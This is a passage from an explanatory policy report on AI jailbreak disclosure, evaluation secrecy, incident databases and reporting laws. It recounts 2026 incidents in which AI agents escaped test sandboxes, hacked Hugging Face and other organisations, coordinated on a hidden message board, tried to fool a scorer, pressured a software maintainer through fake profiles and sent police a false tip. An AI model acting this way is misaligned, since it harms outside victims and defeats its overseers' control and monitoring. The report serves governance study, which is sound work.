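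These agreements stop researchers from publishing a jailbreak that still works, which could help someone build a weapon. But the agreements have no end date. In ordinary computer security, researchers traditionally stayed silent for a few months while the company repaired the flaw, and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. It is unclear whether the AI agreements allow such warnings. A researcher who reported the nonsense string to one developer under these terms might not be allowed to tell the other four.

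Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. When it restored Fable 5, it announced a separate programme for them:

| | Weapons-related jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Yes, once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
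| Warning other developers | Unclear | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure after the suspension, rather than because cyber risks are less severe. The timing supports them, but cyber and biological risks also differ. A company can repair a software flaw that a model has exposed, whereas instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. This is a good reason to keep the instructions secret permanently, but not to hide how many jailbreaks researchers have found or how long repairs took.

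Developers also have reasons to play down reports they receive. A company that advertises how well its model resisted attacks would be embarrassed to confirm a universal jailbreak. Legal scholars have warned that companies may avoid keeping records of risks, because victims could later use the records to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that either motive explains any particular decision, and they give no figures on how often developers grade a jailbreak too low. Outsiders can't calculate this while the grades and criteria remain private.

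### What the indexes measure

Two indexes compare companies more systematically. In one, the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades developers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Summer 2026 edition gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A C+ means the tests have "uneven validity" and "little external input".

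Each grade summarises many practices, so it can hide important differences. Google DeepMind has the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic but, unlike them, it offers no concrete way to report a jailbreak. The grades also depend on the panel's judgement, and another panel might weigh the same evidence differently.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks what companies disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

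The 2025 edition introduced new criteria and added companies, which could have lowered the average even if no company had changed its practices. The index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

### The case for confidentiality

A leak could do more harm when testers have deeper access. Someone who can study a model's filters learns how to get past them, and token probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design. Testers who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

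Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting testers examine a model remotely without copying it, recording what each tester does, and showing sensitive documents only in a supervised room. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of known weaknesses.

Testers also need to keep some information from developers. Developers that see test questions could train on them, and a government's questions may be sensitive. For example, a test of whether a model knows a classified fact about nuclear weapons could reveal that fact to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call the need to protect both developers and testers "mutual privacy", and argue that current arrangements do particularly little to protect testers.

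Technology might eventually protect both testers and developers. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that could run a tester's questions on a developer's model without showing either party the other's material. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model it sells is the one outsiders tested, without revealing the model. But Charnock and colleagues note that these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

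Until then, developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out. A tester that insists on publishing everything may therefore not get to test the next model. This is a reason to let developers keep some technical details private while testing is voluntary. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a test took place, who ran it and what access they had, since publishing those facts wouldn't reveal how to attack or copy a model.

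## Incident databases and reporting laws compared

Incident reports record what AI systems have already done, while tests show what a system might do. Some reports go into public databases, which draw mostly on news coverage, and others go to an authority because a law requires it. Each database and law covers a different set of events, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

### What the databases count

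Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The table compares three databases. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies.

| Database | What counts as an incident | Where reports come from | Near misses |
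|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Contributors submit mainly news articles, and editors review them | Count as incidents |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An event in which AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | A news service supplies articles, and language models sort them | Go into a separate category, hazards |
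| AIAAIC Repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Includes submissions from the public | Count if they become public |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The sixfold difference in incidents may overstate how many more the monitor has found. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a single event can become two entries if a newspaper covers it again a week later. It also picks up articles about general trends or possible weaknesses.

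AIID's editors remove many such entries by hand, but they depend on what contributors happen to read. The database has received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Several submissions often describe the same incident, so there are many more reports than incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They then checked the matches by hand:

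| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, cases of individual people | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, cases of individual people, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The OECD monitor's raw matches rose almost tenfold, but they contained only four separate cases over the two years, half as many as the smaller database. One AIID entry can also represent a great many people. Because two of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users or chatbots, the software that Mengesha and colleagues used estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events that year.

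### Sorting the incidents

To find patterns, researchers need to sort incidents into categories, and AIID offers several schemes for doing this. One records what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records the harm and whether it was tangible or intangible. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is injured, the first scheme might list outdated training data as the cause, and the second might list a physical injury.

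MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses two more classification schemes. The first covers whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. The second divides risks into seven areas with 24 subdivisions.

Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful, because an engineer and a health official have different questions about the same event. They see conflicting legal definitions as a bigger problem, because the legal definition determines whether a company has to report at all. But a scheme can reveal trends only if someone applies it consistently, and nobody has applied any of AIID's schemes to the whole database.

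There is also little evidence on whether two people would classify an incident the same way. Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model's decisions with a human panel's on two questions. The model's decisions differed from the panelists' about as much as the panelists' decisions differed from one another. The researchers describe this as a basic check because the sample was too small to be statistically meaningful.

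### Estimating what the lists miss

If two databases recorded incidents independently, their overlap would indicate how many incidents both had missed. Biologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease.

Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The first list therefore contains 30% of the incidents on the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first also contains 30% of all incidents, so the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. Together the two lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 incidents, so 560 are on neither.

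The estimate would be too low if both lists drew on the news, because a famous case is likely to appear on both and an obscure one on neither. Suppose there really are 1,000 incidents, and the press covers 100 of them widely:

| | All incidents | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Barely covered | 900 | 210 | 120 | 28 |
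| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The first list now contains half of the second list, so the method gives a total of 600 instead of 1,000. Incidents that no journalist would ever hear about don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

Other errors push the estimate up. If an analyst missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists gave them different titles, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The estimate would also rise if the lists concentrated on different languages, because they would overlap less than independent lists.

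Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources, but they did not measure how many incidents appear in both. A capture–recapture estimate from these databases would therefore be more useful as a rough minimum than as a count, and even that would require removing duplicates and matching entries carefully first.

Many incidents are probably also missing because each one has to pass six stages before it enters a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and pass the record on. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and accept it as relevant. If 80% of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, the database would contain about 26% of all incidents. If half got through each stage, it would contain less than 2%.

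Some kinds of harm are probably more likely to go unrecorded than others. A shocking chatbot answer to an American teenager may be in the news within hours, but a credit-scoring model that wrongly marks down people from certain postcodes may never appear in any database, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Companies' automated monitoring also misses some incidents. In an analysis of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

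### News reports and compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare news-based data with compulsory reports. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025.

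The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while AIID recorded at most four incidents. The two counts were weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each source's months separately into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. California's data also showed changes in 2020, 2021 and 2023 that AIID's did not, some of which probably reflected the pandemic and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

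The mismatch is partly due to scope, since California counts minor collisions that no newspaper would mention and AIID includes incidents outside California. The comparison therefore shows that AIID's monthly counts are a poor substitute for a record of collisions, but not that AIID is bad at what it is designed to do.

News-based data can also be slow. Self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, although a few very late articles can greatly increase such an average. After 2021, the median delay for incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) was one day.

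### Why more reports may not mean more risk

AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to figures that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite from Stanford University. Such a count combines three things:

*reports = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports*

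If AI use had doubled between the two years and the share of incidents reported had not changed, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. They would also have fallen by 22% if use had stayed constant and people had become twice as likely to report an incident. The count alone isn't enough to tell these cases from a real increase in danger.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses thus rose by two thirds, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

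These figures depend on broad assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers. OpenAI measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

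California's mileage reports provide a more reliable measure of how much self-driving cars are used. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) stayed roughly flat, while incidents per mile appeared to fall. But the decline was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so when incidents are few, even good data on use may not show whether the incident rate is changing.

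### What the laws require

Legal duties could fill some of the gaps in news-based data because companies must report events that journalists never hear about. The main rules differ in what they cover and who sees the result:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Publication and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | No duty to publish |
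| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | No duty to publish reports or combine them with those under Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | As for Article 73 |
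| EU Code of Practice | The same incidents as Article 55, for developers that sign the code | A staged schedule | The AI Office | Explains how to fulfil Article 55 |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company considers important to investors | Four business days after the company reaches that conclusion | The public | Public from the start |

Some of these duties have little practical effect as of December 2026. Schwab and colleagues list Article 73 as in force, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73's deadlines may therefore apply to few companies before those dates. New York's RAISE Act, which uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, takes effect in January 2027.

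Under California's definition, developers must report four kinds of incident. The first is theft of, or unauthorised access to, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

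Only the fourth part applies before anyone is hurt. Under this wording, a thief could copy a frontier model, and the first part would not apply until someone died or was injured.

The EU defines serious incidents as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This covers many events that California leaves out, but not near misses, which the EU code leaves to the developer's judgement. A developer would normally tell the AI Office about a near miss only if it had reason to think the event seriously undermined its case for the model's safety, and it would do so by updating a safety document rather than filing an incident report.

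Four hypothetical events show how much the definitions differ. The last column uses the definition of "control incident" that US agencies published in October 2026.

| Event | AIID | OECD monitor | EU serious incident | California | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses a model to black out a town for a day | Yes | Incident | Only if the disruption is irreversible or does other serious harm | Only if it counts as catastrophic | No, because the hacker directed the model |
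| The same attack fails because an engineer happens to unplug the right machine | Yes | Hazard | No | No | No |
| A hiring tool illegally rejects older applicants | Yes | Incident | Yes | No | No |
| An agent in training breaks out of its permitted network but harms nobody | Only as a near harm | Hazard at most | No | Only if it deceived the developer and met the other conditions | Yes, if the action was significant |

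A company that operates in both Europe and America would have to check each event against several definitions, the friction that Sidhu and colleagues describe. The different rules also make report counts hard for researchers to compare. If California received five reports in a year and the AI Office received 50, the rules alone could explain the difference.

Reports under the same law may not be comparable either. Companies use the European Commission's template to report when an incident started, when it ended and when they detected it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could be the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. If a medical system gave wrong advice for one day before it was repaired, and patients suffered for a month, one company could truthfully report that the incident lasted a day and another that it lasted a month.

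### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. CAISSI is part of NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to use that term.

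According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). One event can be both, for example if an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers.

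An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent sends a company's files to a stranger because of instructions hidden in a web page, this does not count under the guidance as the agent's own departure from its task. Without such instructions, the same action could be a control incident.

To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know what the agent read and perhaps how it reasoned. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), public databases usually lack this information because it can be sensitive. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether an event was a control incident, even when they know exactly what happened to the victim.

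Under the guidance, companies should report to CISA where the law already requires it, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. They should also inform the public "where appropriate" and as early as they can, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance covers near misses more broadly than any of the laws in the table, but companies can ignore it, and much of what they share may stay inside the government.

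Another limit of the NIST guidance is its narrow audience. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that it mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, not the outsiders whose systems those agents enter. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four frontier developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and more than 80 when he adds other documented cases. The larger figure is his own unverified tally, and his company sells security services. Still, the gap shows how much a total can depend on whose accounts the counter accepts and how they divide a chain of events into incidents.

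NIST is also considering dividing its wider guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most countries have less detailed rules or none. Schwab and colleagues reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 to examine how nineteen countries and the EU govern general-purpose AI. They left out the United States and China to focus on places that do not host a frontier developer.

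Eight of the twenty jurisdictions do not require reports of serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have no national requirement either, but EU law applies there.

Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs an authority to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 19 of these set no consequence for failing to report. Only three combine a fixed deadline with a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

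Outside the EU, no binding rule in force in these jurisdictions requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Some countries use older reporting channels instead. India's cybersecurity authority has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority asks financial firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or generative AI.

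Companies are familiar with these channels, but the channels can miss harms that no one foresaw when the rules were written. For example, a chatbot could give thousands of people dangerous medical advice without any stolen data, service failure or suspicious payment to trigger a report.

South Korea has guidelines that go further on near misses than the EU does, but they are voluntary and cover only the financial sector. They ask firms to report an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system as soon as they are concerned that it may happen. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that people could report to without fear of punishment, in the hope of hearing about more problems.

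Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. The Brazilian rule and the Korean guidelines suggest that this is overstated, although the public would learn little about frontier models from either.

None of the twenty jurisdictions requires anyone to combine reports from different providers. Suppose attackers use the nonsense string against all five companies' models, and each company reports the harm from its own model. Every company would have met its reporting duty, but no authority would be responsible for noticing that the same string had caused all five incidents. If each case was too small to report on its own, the authorities might receive no reports.

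Schwab and colleagues cite research that found similar gaps in California's law, which has no way to combine related incidents that individually fall below its threshold. Their own working paper examines the text of rules, so it can't show how many incidents companies report or whether officials compare reports informally.

### What listed companies tell investors

US securities filings avoid one of these problems because anyone can read and compare them. But *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports that they contain little about AI safety. The paper covers 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. All were on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular reports.

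The filings mostly concerned business matters such as partnerships, licences and financial results. Of those it could classify, a language model rated 4,952 (about two thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most filings appeared under a voluntary catch-all heading, which the researchers take as a sign that companies aren't sure which heading AI events belong under or when they must disclose them.

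This pattern is consistent with selective disclosure but doesn't prove it, because companies also sign many contracts and may have few serious AI failures. The filings provide little information about the largest technology companies, since Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each made between 9 and 14 of them in almost three years.

More than half of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, but often in standard phrases that could apply to any company. Investors can't tell from a warning that AI "may produce errors" whether it has already done so.

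Strauss and colleagues want a dedicated heading for AI incidents, modelled on the one that securities regulators introduced for cyberattacks in 2023. They say the cyber rule has made disclosures faster and easier to compare, though their brief gives no measurements of the improvement. Under an AI heading, each company would still judge which incidents matter to investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside this system when Strauss and colleagues wrote, because their shares did not trade publicly. Hoefer's article notes that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. A listing would require it to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but wouldn't create a general duty to disclose alarming behaviour by its models. The news outlet CNA reported in September that a US company that finds such behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to publish it, unless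 the behaviour involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry-specific rule.

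## How news of the 2026 incidents travelled

In several incidents in 2026, AI models acted on real computer systems during training or testing. The AI companies, the victims and government officials have since published many of the dates, so readers can trace how the news travelled and where it was delayed.

People hear late about an incident either because nobody noticed it sooner or because somebody noticed it but didn't pass the news on. Fragmentation can cause only the second kind of delay, because people can't report an incident until they notice it.

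### Dates and delays

| Incident | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–27 July | From 27 July | Unknown | 30 July |
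| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | Unknown | By 9 September | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| Models act on the live internet in an AISI test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AISI is part of the government | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unknown | September | September | Unknown |
| A Claude model files US visa applications | May and August | Unknown | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
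| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | By 9 October |

Some of these dates are approximate, so the delays below are ranges. Late September here means the 21st to the 30th, and early October means the 1st to the 9th.

| Incident | Days from event to detection | Days from detection to notice | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
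| Hugging Face | 8–9 | 0–1 | 9 |
| Three organisations (earliest case) | 84–117 | 0–4, if Anthropic could reach the organisation | At least 88 |
| Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | 63–121 |
| Visa application in May | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 |
| Visa applications in August | Unknown | Unknown | 38–68 |
| False police tip | 52–91 | 1–18 | 62–100 |

Where the delays before and after the developer noticed an incident are both known, the delay before was longer. The police tip is the least clear-cut case. Even if Anthropic spotted the tip on 21 September and waited until 9 October to tell the police, that 18-day wait was shorter than the 52 or more days it took to notice the tip.

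These figures probably understate the harm that closed channels do, because both tables include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. There is also no similar group of incidents in which everyone reported to one shared body, so nobody can measure how much faster the news would have travelled that way.

### How OpenAI found out

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several warnings that came before the attack:

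- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents going online when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

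OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The first came about eight weeks before the company identified its agents' connection to the attack. The delay arose inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant, so better links between developers, governments and databases would not have prevented it.

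OpenAI shared some of the news quickly. On 6 July, a day after staff discovered the damage to Artifactory, it told the program's maker, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had used. Reporting a software flaw to its maker is routine in computer security. OpenAI had no equally settled procedure for cases where agents secretly cooperate, and it has since begun to write one.

Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI did, though accounts of the exact date differ. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests the 13th or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last attacker action in Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes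 in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, was on 13 July, so the detection would have been on about the 11th.

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack. The company said it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. For the next five days the public had only the victim's account, and Axios based *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on it.

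OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a seemingly unrelated alert led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had stolen them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

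Divided channels can account for at most three days of this delay, from 17 to 20 July. Hugging Face's records of the attack contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If Hugging Face had already found the address when OpenAI called, and had mentioned it, OpenAI might have identified its agents before 19 July, when they took over more of OpenAI's systems. But it is unclear when Hugging Face found the address, and a company still investigating an attack has good reason not to share its evidence with every worried customer.

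### What the later reports changed

OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Over the next five weeks, several sources added to this account or corrected it.

On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, so "pre-release" had been misleading. It added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction at about the same time. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the length it had given for the attack and its description of the stolen datasets. On 30 July it also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had not taken part in OpenAI's tests. On 5 August OpenAI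 staff told a security conference that the agents' message board dated back to May.

Two long reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

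They also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

The difference affects what other developers should do. If agents break in to steal answers, developers can protect the answers better, but that won't help much if agents want to deceive whatever is checking their work. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report could easily have missed the difference, because its introduction still describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the tasks.

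The outside researchers depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them publish only 30 extracts from the agents' written reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

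Even so, the arrangement produced public knowledge that probably would not otherwise exist. The researchers' first visit was meant to last two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data they had, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more.

But their agreement did not cover the warnings in May or how OpenAI investigated the attack. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of much of what it knew before July and when it knew it, which is the information most relevant to whether it could have acted sooner.

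Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the prompt it had given the agents. She found OpenAI's report noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems.

### How one disclosure led to another

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic began its review two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, according to an extract that Willison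 (2026) quotes.

The earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed since April, but Anthropic found it within days of starting to look. This is the best evidence from 2026 that news from one developer can speed up detection at another. The detection also helped the victims. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

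Nothing OpenAI saw in late May could have prevented an incident in April, but an earlier warning could have helped Anthropic discover it sooner. If OpenAI had alerted other developers on 27 June, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic's review would have started on 29 June, 24 days earlier than it did. The April incident would still have gone unnoticed for at least 60 days.

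Even that may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's staff did not think the June alert justified stopping a test and so had little reason to warn anyone else about it. A private note about odd behaviour on an internal server might also have worried Anthropic less than the news that a rival's agents had hacked a well-known company.

### The shared contractor

Anthropic's three July incidents all happened in tests that involved Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, and his colleagues named the company in a letter sent to Anthropic on 10 August. According to the letter, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it wasn't.

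Meta and Google separately disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular ran. That fits SC Media's finding that a single faulty scenario led to the disclosures by several customers of one testing firm. When each customer describes only its own case, readers may think that three companies made different mistakes. Irregular was the only party involved in all three sets of tests, so it was in the best position to see a common cause.

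Irregular may not have been able to warn Meta and Google in time. It could have done so only if it had already noticed the problem, its contracts let it tell one customer about another's test, and Meta and Google had yet to run tests with the same fault. If nobody at Irregular or Anthropic noticed anything before 23 July, a warning after that date could have helped Meta and Google find old incidents sooner but could have prevented only later ones.

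Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. If Irregular had seen something in April and kept it confidential, the division between its customers could account for three months of the delay. If it had seen nothing, late detection would explain the whole delay.

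A shared contractor also can't explain every incident. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake. A warning about one cause would not have fixed the other, but advice to check old test records for internet access would have helped in both cases.

### What a second source revealed

On 4 August AISI reported that models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In the worst case, according to Casar's first letter, an agent powered by Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for this test.

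Anthropic said in a statement on X, quoted by CNN (2026), that the conditions had been deliberately permissive and that it was working with AISI to get more details. AISI evidently knew things about the incident that Anthropic, the model's developer, did not. AISI's report showed that switching off the internet connection in Irregular's tests would not remove the underlying behaviour.

In July Anthropic attributed the three incidents to faults in the test set-up and its operations. Casar and his colleagues questioned whether the evidence supported that. On 9 September Anthropic changed its explanation and reported two recurring problems with the models themselves: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm to complete a narrow task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

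Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in the same day. Its first search had missed the case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no others.

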